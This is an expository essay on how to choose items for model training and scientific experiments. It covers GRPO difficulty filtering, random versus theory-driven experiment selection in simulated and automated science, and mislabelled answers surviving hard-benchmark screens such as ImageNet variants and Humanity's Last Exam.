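Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, shows most clearly why variance matters. The model attempts the same problem several times, often eight. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so training favours no answer over another.

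With a pass rate of p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and all eight succeed with probability p⁸.

| Pass rate | Variance | All eight fail | No signal (all fail or all succeed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0% | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

An error-seeking rule would choose the items at the top of this table first, but the model learns nothing from them until an attempt succeeds. At a pass rate of 1%, the model needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

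Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G attempts succeed. This is 0.5 when four of eight attempts succeed and 0.33 when only one does, so a single success still produces an update two-thirds as large. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the update is proportional to the square of these numbers, so a single success produces an update only 44% as large. Part of the preference for middling items therefore depends on the training method. The rest comes from how rarely a hard item produces any success. Bay and Yearick calculate that in Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, and 17% of groups of 64 still would give none.

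Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer another argument for middling items. Training often includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The distance from the starting model to the best model under that penalty is

log(1 − p + p × exp(1/β)) − p/β.

Bae and colleagues state that this distance is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5. That isn't quite right, because with β = 1 and p = 0.5 the distance is 0.120, below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The formula is a good approximation only when the penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the distance is largest at a pass rate of about 0.1, so by this measure a model has more to gain on hard items. The better argument for middling items is that a model can learn from a success only after it happens to produce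 one.

The noisy television problem can also occur here. A model that guesses at true-or-false questions has a pass rate of about 0.5, so the rule selects those questions, even though a correct guess is no evidence of sound reasoning. Problems with numerical answers mostly avoid this.

### Filtering by pass rate

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports the best-known test of filtering. Its "dynamic sampling" discards problems on which the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, and draws new ones until the batch is full. A model with 32 billion parameters trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Because dynamic sampling was added last, its eight-point gain might depend partly on the earlier changes.

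*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight substantially increased computation without improving accuracy. It attributes the lack of improvement to the filter, which can remove a problem's correct answers and leave only the worse ones. But DAPO drops whole groups, not single answers, so the two studies may not have tested the same filter.

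Bae and colleagues tried stricter filters on a 3-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts per problem. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Pass rate between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Only the hardest or only the easiest removed | 23.8 to 25.9 |

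The one-sided filters all did worse than no filter. Removing only the problems on which every attempt failed gave a score of 24.9. Those problems provide no signal, and the filter replaces them with others, including ones the model always solves, so it shouldn't do much harm. Differences of a point or so may therefore be chance. The gain of nearly four points from the best filter is more convincing, and a 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 39.6 to 41.8. With the narrowest filter, the model learnt in the fewest updates, but filling each batch took many more attempts, so training took longer overall.

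Pass rates also go out of date as the model trains. When Bae and colleagues chose the problems before training instead of during it, the best result was 28.4. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) followed 1,495 school mathematics problems through training and found that 55% of them had success rates that varied by at least 0.25. Most problems that left their original difficulty band later returned to it, so they didn't simply get easier. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that easier problems helped more early in training and harder ones helped more once progress levelled off.

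### The case for very hard items

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) appear to contradict all this in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They had several models attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five times. They then trained each model on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of the problems, or on a random tenth. Training on the hardest tenth worked best for every model. The table shows the gain in accuracy for two of the models, and how often a group of attempts contained both successes and failures.

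| Training problems | Gain, Qwen3-4B | Mixed groups | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 points | 4% | 36.5 points | 21% |
| Middle | 26.7 points | 25% | 39.4 points | 42% |
| Hardest | 34.2 points | 34% | 40.3 points | 55% |
| Random | 29.5 points | 19% | 39.4 points | 39% |

The third and fifth columns resolve most of the contradiction. These models could already solve many school problems, so the hardest tenth contained the most problems that they solved only some of the time. Pikus and colleagues give the same explanation. "Hard" here means hard compared with the rest of GSM8K, and an error-seeking rule does well on a pool where few problems are too hard for the model. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on hard problems improved on a more difficult competition, but it rose from 33% to 40% on 15 questions, a difference of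 one question.

The result reverses on harder pools. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted competition problems by whether a model solved them in eight attempts. Problems it never solved were the least useful for training, and easy and medium problems together did better than the full set. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the three easiest levels of a mathematics dataset scored 29.0% on level 4, while one trained on all five levels scored 24.9%.

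Training on hard items can harm a model as well as waste computation. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO gives that success a weight of √7, about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem to which the model wrote only "40", with no reasoning. The answer was correct, so training reinforced the response. When the researchers trained models on one problem at a time, some hard problems helped, but many made the models worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

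The argument for very hard items is stronger when the goal is for the model to solve a problem at least once in, say, 256 attempts, as in a search for a proof that a computer can check. At a pass rate of 5%, the model already has a 99.9998% chance of doing so. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) concludes that only problems with no successes so far can add much to this measure. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) similarly finds that GRPO improves results on easy problems more than on hard ones. Discarding every group in which all attempts failed would therefore remove the problems that matter for this goal. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead gives hard problems more attempts, so that they are more likely to produce a success.

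How often models get past this barrier unaided varies a lot. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard. *POPE* (2026) found that prolonged training produced a success on only about 6% of a set of hard problems, and that adding easy problems could interfere with learning. By contrast, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trained models without an answer key, followed 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts, and the model eventually solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of that is luck, since a problem with a constant pass rate of 1% has an 80% chance of at least one success in 160 attempts. But average accuracy on these problems also rose, so the model must have learnt something too, probably in part from other problems.

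*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) points out that the reward is zero for every unsolved problem, so the reward alone can't be used to tell which ones are nearly within reach. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that a small model failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts, and that guidance from a teacher could turn such problems into useful training data. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 problems that a model never solved, identified the skills needed to solve them, and gave the model a simpler problem that used one of those skills. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy on them rose from zero to 46.9%. Its worst failures were useful for deciding what to teach it, although it would have learned nothing from training on those problems directly.

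## The case for choosing experiments at random

Random choice ignores the model entirely, unlike rules that calculate the value of each answer. The argument for it is that a theory should work across the whole range of items it covers, and a random sample resembles that range. Researchers use the term "representative sampling" for drawing items at random from the population they want to draw conclusions about.

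Let p(x) be how common item x is in that population, and q(x) how common it is in the data. Fitting a theory f means minimising

Σ q(x) × loss(f, x),

but the quantity people want to be small is

Σ p(x) × loss(f, x).

Random choice makes q match p on average, which the other rules usually don't. The mismatch matters little if one of the available theories is right about every item, because that theory minimises both sums. If every available theory is wrong somewhere, q affects where the errors end up, as it did when active learning fitted a straight line to a curve.

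Choosing items where a theory does worst can make it less accurate across the population, as an invented example shows. Suppose people say yes to 20% of ordinary items and 80% of odd ones, and a tenth of all items are odd. A crude theory predicts the same rate of yes for every item. Fitted to a random sample, it predicts 26%, and its average correctable error is 0.032. An experimenter looking for errors finds that the theory does worst on odd items, so takes half the data from them. Refitted to these data, the theory predicts 50%, and its average correctable error across the population nearly triples, to 0.09.

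But the experimenter's data also clearly show two kinds of item, and a theory with two rates would have no correctable error. So the outcome depends heavily on whether the experimenter refits the old theory or replaces it.

### Tricky questions and convenient games

Psychologists have argued about how to choose questions in studies of overconfidence. In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, Jessica Hullman recalls an example from Gerd Gigerenzer. A study might ask people whether Rome or New York is further south, and how confident they are. Rome is warmer but further north, so judging by temperature, which usually works, gives the wrong answer. If researchers pick many questions like this, people will look overconfident even if their confidence is appropriate for questions in general. Gigerenzer's remedy was to consider the larger set that such questions come from,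 such as all pairs of large cities in the world.

A reader of Hullman's post describes a similar dispute among economists about 20 years earlier, over whether Nash equilibrium predicts how people play games. Each camp's experiments supported its own view, because each had picked games that suited it. The economist Alvin Roth and colleagues then tried testing the theory on randomly selected games.

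These examples are about judging a finished theory, and random items are clearly good for that. The claim that random items are also the best for building a theory is bolder.

### Simulated scientists

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman make the bolder claim in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, which they released as a preprint in 2022 and published in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026.

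The scientists are computer programs that explore artificial worlds. Each world has 20 or 100 measurable properties, and its observations form 2, 10 or 30 clusters with normally distributed values. If the world were an alien species, the properties might include height, weight, memory and brain size. To run an experiment, a scientist sets one property to a chosen value, and the simulation draws values for the others according to how likely they are given that choice.

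Each theory is a small autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers (three or six here) and reconstructs the observation from them. The loss is the reconstruction error. The scientists work in groups that each run 300 experiments. They update their theories as data arrive, and in some simulations they share their observations or theories.

Dubova and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing those experiments. The table gives each strategy's effect on the reconstruction error, relative to random choice, across 9,060 simulations. The effects are in the same units as the error, and a negative number means a smaller error.

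| Strategy | What the scientist tries next | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anything | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | Something unlike past observations | +158 | +262 |
| Disagreement and falsification | Something near a past observation that meets both descriptions below | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | Something near a past observation that the theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
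| Disagreement | Something near a past observation on which two scientists' theories differ | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | Something near a past observation that the theory explains well but a colleague's theory predicts differently | −431 | +720 |
| Confirmation | Something near a past observation that the theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |

The scientists who used their theories to choose experiments explained the world less well than those who chose experiments at random, even though they explained their own data better. They could not notice this because they could check a theory only against data that their group had collected. In Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress".

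To see how the illusion could arise, suppose the world has ten equally common clusters and a theory describes only three of them well. Scientists who collect data from just those three will find that the theory explains nearly all their data, even though it explains only about three-tenths of the world. If they sampled all ten, they would see how much the theory fails to explain.

Dubova and colleagues also measured how varied each scientist's observations were and how well they represented the world. Confirmation produced the most representative but least varied observations, and novelty did the reverse. Random choice came second on both measures. Ranking the strategies by variety gives the same order as ranking them by error on the whole world, except that novelty and random choice swap places.

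Dubova and colleagues don't think this is simply overfitting, where a theory fits its data too closely and predicts badly as a result, because groups with a smaller error on their own data also tended to have a smaller error on the whole world (a rank correlation of 0.35). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the simulations mixed easy and hard worlds. A hard world probably raises both errors, which would produce a positive correlation even if overfitting were common.

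In a follow-up study, Dubova and colleagues tested whether seeking novelty helps at the beginning, when the scientists know almost nothing. The strategies did about equally well at first, but random choice was ahead by the time a group had collected 40 to 60 observations, and its lead kept growing. Another follow-up tested whether theory-driven choice works only for scientists who already have good theories, by first giving each scientist 10, 50 or 100 random observations. The ranking hardly changed. Once the scientists began using their theories to choose experiments, they fell further and further behind those who continued to choose at random.

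### Four models of human thought

Because artificial clusters bear little resemblance to psychological data, Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, replaced them with four established models of how people perform a task. The tasks were sorting an object into a category while ignoring a distracting one, choosing between two gambles, the Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a colour word, or reading the word), and switching between two tasks. The models produced the data, so the right answer was known for every possible condition.

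The theory was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the experimental factors and their interactions into a probability. Each simulation began with ten evenly spaced conditions, then ran for 50 cycles. In each cycle, the program chose ten new conditions, collected the results and refitted the regression. Musslick and colleagues ran every combination of task and strategy 20 times, then measured the mean squared error over all permitted conditions.

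Besides random choice, they tried four strategies. Novelty picks the condition furthest from earlier ones, and "least confident" is uncertainty sampling. Model comparison picks the conditions on which regressions with and without interactions disagree most. Falsification is AutoRA's method, which trains a network to predict the theory's errors. The table gives the final error for random choice and how much each strategy added to that error.

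| Task | Random | Novelty | Least confident | Model comparison | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | 0.0739 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | +0.0287 | +0.0188 |
| Gambles | 0.3947 | −0.0009 | +0.0008 | +0.0051 | −0.0090 |
| Stroop | 0.2310 | −0.0018 | +0.0067 | +0.0087 | +0.0087 |
| Task switching | 0.0467 | −0.0004 | −0.0020 | +0.0172 | +0.0107 |

All the differences for model comparison and falsification are statistically significant, as is the difference for least confident on the Stroop task. Falsification increased the error by 25% for categorisation, 23% for task switching and 4% for the Stroop task, and reduced it by 2% for gambles. Model comparison increased the error on all four tasks, but the two regressions it compared were so similar that this is hardly a fair test of choosing items on which rival theories disagree.

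The errors are strangely large. Always predicting the average outcome would give a mean squared error equal to the variance of the outcomes. Random sampling should estimate that variance well, and for gambles it was 0.196. The fitted regression's error was 0.395, about twice as large, and the ratio is between 1.9 and 2.2 for the other three tasks. Unless the two figures are on different scales, 50 cycles of research produced theories that predicted worse than a constant, which is a weak basis for ranking the strategies.

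### Does random choice win by covering more ground?

Musslick and colleagues think random choice did well because it covered more of the space of possible experiments, while the theory-driven strategies stayed in narrow regions. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.51 between the final error and the variance of the collected outcomes across 397 simulations.

But this correlation is positive, so simulations with more varied data tended to end with larger errors. If random choice worked well because it produced varied data, the correlation should be negative.

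This is probably because the calculation pools the four tasks. Under random choice, gambles had the most varied outcomes and the largest errors, while task switching had the least varied outcomes and the smallest errors. Such differences between tasks can create a positive correlation whatever the relationship within each task. Within individual tasks, the correlation between the five strategies' average error and variance is about −0.5 for categorisation, −0.5 for task switching, −0.9 for the Stroop task and 0 for gambles. Three of the four correlations are therefore in the expected direction, but each is based on only five strategies.

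There are also clear exceptions. Falsification's only win was on gambles, where its variance was 0.030, compared with 0.196 for random choice. The least-confident strategy had the lowest variance in every task and still matched random choice in three of them. It selects conditions where the predicted probability is close to 0.5, so it collects similar outcomes. Experiments from all over the space can have similar results, so variance of outcomes is a poor measure of coverage.

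The coverage explanation may well be right, even though the correlation doesn't support it. Choosing experiments for novelty spreads them over the whole space without regard to the theory, and it did as well as random choice in all four tasks. Maps of the chosen conditions also show that falsification and model comparison clustered their experiments in small areas.

Choosing experiments for their novelty did worse than choosing at random in Dubova and colleagues' simulations, probably because some observations in their worlds are much more common than others. A scientist who seeks novelty there will collect many rare observations. Musslick and colleagues gave every permitted condition equal weight in the final score, so no condition was rare.

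### Refitting a theory or replacing it

In a comment under Hullman's post, a reader named Finn objects that the falsification strategy in Dubova and colleagues' study may not be what Popper had in mind. The simulated scientists who use it choose experiments near an earlier failure, whereas a real attempt at refutation might test an extreme case that nobody has looked at, or an assumption on which the rest of the theory depends. Dubova replies that the simulation may even have favoured falsification, because the scientists can probably learn more from a gradual measure of failure than from a simple pass or fail.

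The objection is weaker against Musslick and colleagues' falsification method, which predicts errors at conditions nobody has tried, but that method still lost on three tasks.

Both studies have a more serious problem, which is that when a theory failed, the program could change only the theory's parameters, not its form. An autoencoder kept its three hidden units, and a logistic regression remained a logistic regression. The programs were like the experimenter who refits a single rate to two kinds of item and never thinks of using two. Musslick and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the most challenging part of theory discovery, which is finding the right form for the theory.

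Fudenberg and Liang's work on games shows what can happen when people are free to replace a theory. They found little reason to change their theory when they studied random games, but developed a better one after studying games they chose because the theory would probably fail. This is only one case, and nobody knows what they would have found by studying as many random games closely, but the simulations couldn't have produced a result like it.

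However, scientists often keep a theory for years and adjust its details, and the simulations may describe that kind of research quite well.

### Random with respect to what?

Someone has to define the set of possible experiments before one can be drawn at random. The simulations used a fixed list of properties or factors, each with a range. Hullman points out that in real research, defining this set already takes some theory about what matters. Dubova and colleagues agree that theories help scientists choose the dimensions, and say that their results don't address this use of theory.

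Even with an agreed list of factors, "at random" has more than one meaning. Suppose an experimenter can set the brightness of a light anywhere from 1 to 1,000 units. If every unit is equally likely, about 90% of the experiments will use a brightness above 100. If each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000) is equally likely, only a third will. These two ways of choosing at random could favour different theories.

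Behavioural scientists have had a similar argument about integrative experiment design, a proposal by Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues. Researchers would map the space of possible experiments, sample from across it, and look for theories that predict the results everywhere, instead of running one study at a time. This would make it much harder to pick convenient games. *Experiment commensurability does not necessitate research consolidation*, a reply to the proposal, objects that some combinations of context and population are impossible or so unlikely that they hardly matter. It argues that a good general theory should apply to common situations, and that explaining all the variation in the space is not always a sensible goal.

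Dubova, Sloman and colleagues (2024), in *Explore your experimental designs and theories before you exploit them!*, worry instead that the approach may be "prematurely exploitative", because it could discourage researchers from exploring other kinds of experiments and theories. Sampling at random from a poorly chosen set of possible experiments would not solve that problem.

### Rare failures and average scores

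Random choice is also slow to find anything rare. Suppose a theory fails only when three independent factors are each in the top tenth of their range, which happens in 1 experiment out of 1,000. The chance that 300 random experiments include at least one such case is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Failures that appear only with a particular pair of items, like the Allais paradox, are even harder to find by random selection. Selecting the items where a model is most wrong can miss them too, but a search like Mullainathan and Rambachan's is much more likely to find them.

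Both simulation studies average the error over the whole space, so a discovery like this, which might fix a failure that affects 1 condition in 1,000, would barely change the score. Peter G., a reader of Hullman's post, argues that scientists want "useful accuracy even at the expense of some useless accuracy". A small anomaly can matter far more than its share of the space if it leads to a better theory.

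The average also favours random choice more directly, because random experimenters draw their data from the same distribution that the final score uses, so q equals p by design. Active learning still often beats random sampling on average accuracy when the model is roughly right, but drawing from the scoring distribution is a large advantage when the theories can't fit the world.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) has a different goal, which is to recover the true equation or mechanism. A language model proposes several hypotheses, and the system chooses experiments that would distinguish between them. On three sets of simulated problems, it recovered more of the true equations and mechanisms than earlier methods did, with fewer experiments. The comparison is between whole systems, so the choice of experiments may explain only part of the improvement.

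Average accuracy is still a reasonable goal for someone who wants predictions. An employer or a hospital using a theory of human decisions will mostly apply it to ordinary cases, which a theory developed on unusual cases could predict poorly.

### An experiment that could settle it

More simulations probably won't settle the question, because their results depend so much on how the programmers represent a theory. A better test would run the full cycle of experiment and revision many times with human participants, and vary only the rule for choosing items. Every run would start from the same theories, collect the same number of answers and use the same method to invent new theories, including theories of a new form. Each final theory would then predict new answers to two sets of items, one drawn at random and one on which the theories disagree. If random choice did better on both sets, the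 case for it would be very strong. If each rule did better on its own kind of item, the choice would depend on what the theory is for.

This used to be impractical, but AI systems can now run the whole cycle. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Auto-Psych. Language-model agents write theories as computer programs, and the system recruits people online to test them, choosing items by expected information gain. In one of its tasks, people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. Each run had three experiments, each with about 40 participants paid $1.40 each. Twenty runs would therefore cost roughly $3,400 per rule in participant payments, before platform fees and computation.

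Prystawski and colleagues mention Dubova's result and leave the comparison to future work, but their data come closest to testing it with real people. In a second task, participants heard a one-word description of an object, such as "glasses", and had to pick the picture that the speaker probably meant. Three runs of Auto-Psych each produced a new theory. Prystawski and colleagues then tested these theories on 1,108 new people, using 156 displays chosen for information and 156 chosen at random. The table shows how much better each new theory predicted the answers than the best starting theory did, as a difference in total log probability with its standard error.

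| Run | Informative displays | Random displays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +142 ± 27 | +56 ± 22 |
| 2 | +27 ± 21 | −18 ± 11 |
| 3 | +29 ± 20 | +32 ± 12 |

Run 2 looks like a mild case of the illusion of progress. Its theory did better than the best starting theory on the kind of display used to develop it, but worse on random ones. Neither result alone is significant, and the gap between them is about 1.9 standard errors, so it could be chance. The theories from runs 1 and 3 beat the best starting theory on random displays too. Choosing experiments by theory evidently didn't ruin them, though Auto-Psych also fitted every theory to about 49,000 answers from earlier studies, which may have helped.

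*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for AutoCog, a system that designs each experiment so that two rival theories make different predictions. In one run, 250 people chose between products using expert ratings of varying reliability. The winning theory's mean squared error was 0.0097 on the experiments from that run and almost four times as large, 0.0377, on an older study that AutoCog did not design, though that study also differed in its participants and items. The winning theory still predicted the older study better than the best established theory, which had an error of 0.0537.

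None of these results shows whether random items would have led to even better theories. Finding out would require running the random version, which Auto-Psych's third task makes possible without recruiting anyone. In that task, people saw a few numbers, such as 8, 16 and 32, and judged whether another number belonged with them. Prystawski and colleagues let the system choose items from an existing dataset of 272,700 of these judgments, 280 items at a time with nine answers each. The resulting theories beat the established ones on items the system had never chosen. Repeating those runs with 280 random items at a time would give a direct comparison on real human answers.

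## Whether the model is wrong or the answer key is

Random choice also doesn't favor items with mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the recorded answers in a pool are wrong, about 5% of those in a random sample will be wrong too. Choosing the items where the model is most wrong can raise that share, as item D in the invented example showed. So when a model does terribly on an item, somebody has to find out whether the model lacks some knowledge or the item is faulty.

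Guo measured how often the label is wrong, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images because people have relabelled them twice. In one relabelling, ReImageNet, annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object. An original label counts as wrong if the object it names isn't among the boxes, which is true of 11.1% of them. In the other, ReaL, people accepted or rejected labels that a set of models had proposed, and 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to the results.

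Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images and based the main results on 66 of the 67 that had trained on ImageNet's own labels. One ResNet-50, a standard older network, misclassifies about a quarter of the images, and 28% of its mistakes are on images with a wrong label. All 66 classifiers misclassify the same 1,892 images. Of those, 61% have wrong labels according to ReImageNet (the figure mentioned earlier) and 69% according to ReaL.

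Another 26% of the surviving images aren't really hard either. Their labels are correct, but they show several objects, so a classifier that names a different one gets no credit. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single object that none of the classifiers could name, which is what someone building a hard test wants.

### Why wrong labels survive

Suppose a share π of all labels are wrong, a share c of the mislabelled images survive the screen, and a share f of all images survive it. Out of N images, πN are mislabelled and πcN of those survive, while fN images survive in total. The share of survivors with a wrong label is therefore

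θ = πcN / fN = πc/f.

For the screen of 66 classifiers, about 21% of mislabelled images survive, compared with about 1.7% of correctly labelled ones. Out of 1,000 images, 111 have wrong labels and about 23 of those survive. The other 889 have correct labels and about 15 survive. That makes 38 survivors, so f is 3.8% and

θ = 0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038 ≈ 61%.

Mislabelled images are a small minority of the pool, but they are about 12 times as likely as correctly labelled ones to pass the filter. Nearly four-fifths of them are still removed, because at least one of the 66 classifiers gives the same wrong answer as the key.

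The formula also implies that as models improve, fewer correctly labelled images survive, so a larger share of the survivors are mislabelled. If only 0.2% of the correctly labelled images survived and nothing else changed, about 23 of the 25 survivors would be mislabelled. The same pattern appears in Guo's data, where the share of a single classifier's mistakes that have wrong labels rises from 18% for AlexNet, the weakest of the 66 classifiers, to 42% for the most accurate. On CIFAR-10, most people disagree with only 0.8% of the labels, but 7 of the 13 images kept by one strict screen were mislabelled.

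People who clean datasets use nearly the same method to find labeling errors. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label, then took the lowest-ranked images, as many as had survived the screen. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% had also survived the screen.

The exact figure of 61% depends on what counts as a wrong label. ReImageNet and ReaL together mark 9,858 labels as wrong, but they agree on only 3,008 of them. The share of wrong labels still rises steeply under both, so the main result doesn't depend on which one is right.

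### A curve that predicts the damage

Guo tried 482 screens of different strictness. Some required more classifiers to fail, while others required the same classifier to fail on several random crops of the image. Most of the screens fall close to a single curve, on which the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of survivors halves. The fitted relationship is log c = 0.259 + 0.528 log f, and combining it with the formula above gives

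θ ≈ 1.30 × π × f^(−0.472).

This describes the data but has no theory behind it, and it can't hold for every screen. On ImageNet, it reaches 100% when about 1.6% of the images remain.

Guo fitted the curve to the 66 classifiers, then used it to predict the results for two groups left out of the fit: 22 models that match images to text, and 14 models first trained on very large collections of other images. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for both groups. That is impressive, but the images were the same, so the result only shows that the curve works for new models.

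A harder test was to replay the rules behind published benchmarks on the validation images. ImageNet-D's builders kept computer-generated pictures that four models failed. ImageNet-Hard's builders kept images that one image–text model got wrong on all 324 zoomed crops. ImageNet-A's builders kept photographs from the web that ResNet-50 misclassified. Guo also ran the strictest screen on ImageNet-V2, a second set of 10,000 photographs that other researchers had gathered by ImageNet's original procedure. (Guo fitted slightly different curves to different kinds of screen, and the predictions below come from those.)

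| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 classes | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, all 1,000 classes | 6.9% | 32.1% | 28.1% |
| All 66 classifiers fail, ImageNet-V2 | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The large miss on ImageNet-A arises because the benchmark covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its screen let the model choose only among those 200. The model couldn't confuse an image with any of the other 800 classes, so many fewer images survived the screen. But this restriction removes correctly labelled and mislabelled images at about the same rate, so c falls along with f and θ hardly changes.

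The curve predicted far too few errors on ImageNet-V2, which is a more worrying miss for anyone who wants to use it. It also predicted too few for the strictest screens on CIFAR-10. Anyone building a dataset from a new pool of images would have to check by hand some of the images that pass the screen.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The same problem arises with language models, and the best-known case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, created it because they wanted a test that leading models could not already pass. Its 2,500 questions come from nearly 1,000 specialists and range from mathematics to the bones of hummingbirds.

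*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a later paper from the two organisations, describes the admission rule, which screened for questions that models got wrong. Before submitting a question, its writer had to test it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had a short exact answer, every model had to answer incorrectly. If it was multiple-choice, one model could be right, in case it had guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

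A question with a wrong answer key can easily defeat six models, even if the writer doesn't know the key is wrong. About 19% of attempts got through, so f is about 0.19. If nearly every question with a wrong key gets through, c is close to 1 and θ is about π/0.19, or more than five times π. For example, if 5% of attempts had a wrong key, about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers would. The 5% is invented, and writers may have tried several versions of the same question, but the example shows how a low rate of honest mistakes among attempts could produce a high rate among the questions reviewers see.

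A lot therefore depended on the reviewers, who had graduate degrees in the relevant fields. Each question received one to three reviews before the organisers or expert reviewers gave final approval. But the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify the full solution. According to FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, reviewers could skip this if it would take more than five minutes.

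In July 2025, FutureHouse published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own software, it found that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

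One of FutureHouse's examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, they predict it would be a solid rather than a gas, and some doubt that it is noble. A model that answered "radon" would be marked wrong, and it's hard to see what knowledge it would be missing. FutureHouse blamed the incentives, which rewarded writers for questions that models got wrong.

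### The organisers' reply

The organisers did another review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when they counted every question that at least one reviewer disputed. They estimate 15.4% for the whole exam, after asking students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions. They say this is in line with other well-known benchmarks.

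They mainly argue that one reviewer isn't enough for questions this specialised. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, showing that the official answer was right. Some questions also draw on the question writers' own laboratory work, which an outsider can't look up. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, while the critics were looking for proof of an open-ended answer.

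The first point is good, and it probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The second is weaker, because if only the writer can check an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong. The organisers also settled disputes by discussion until the auditors and the question's author agreed, and authors have a reason to defend their own questions. Even at the lowest estimate, with 15.4% of the keys wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

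### The 2026 revision

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models made eight attempts each as a further check. A second group of experts then decided what to keep. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For questions that seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a final expert chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The reviewers labelled the remaining 689 "uncertain" because they couldn't establish whether the questions were sound.

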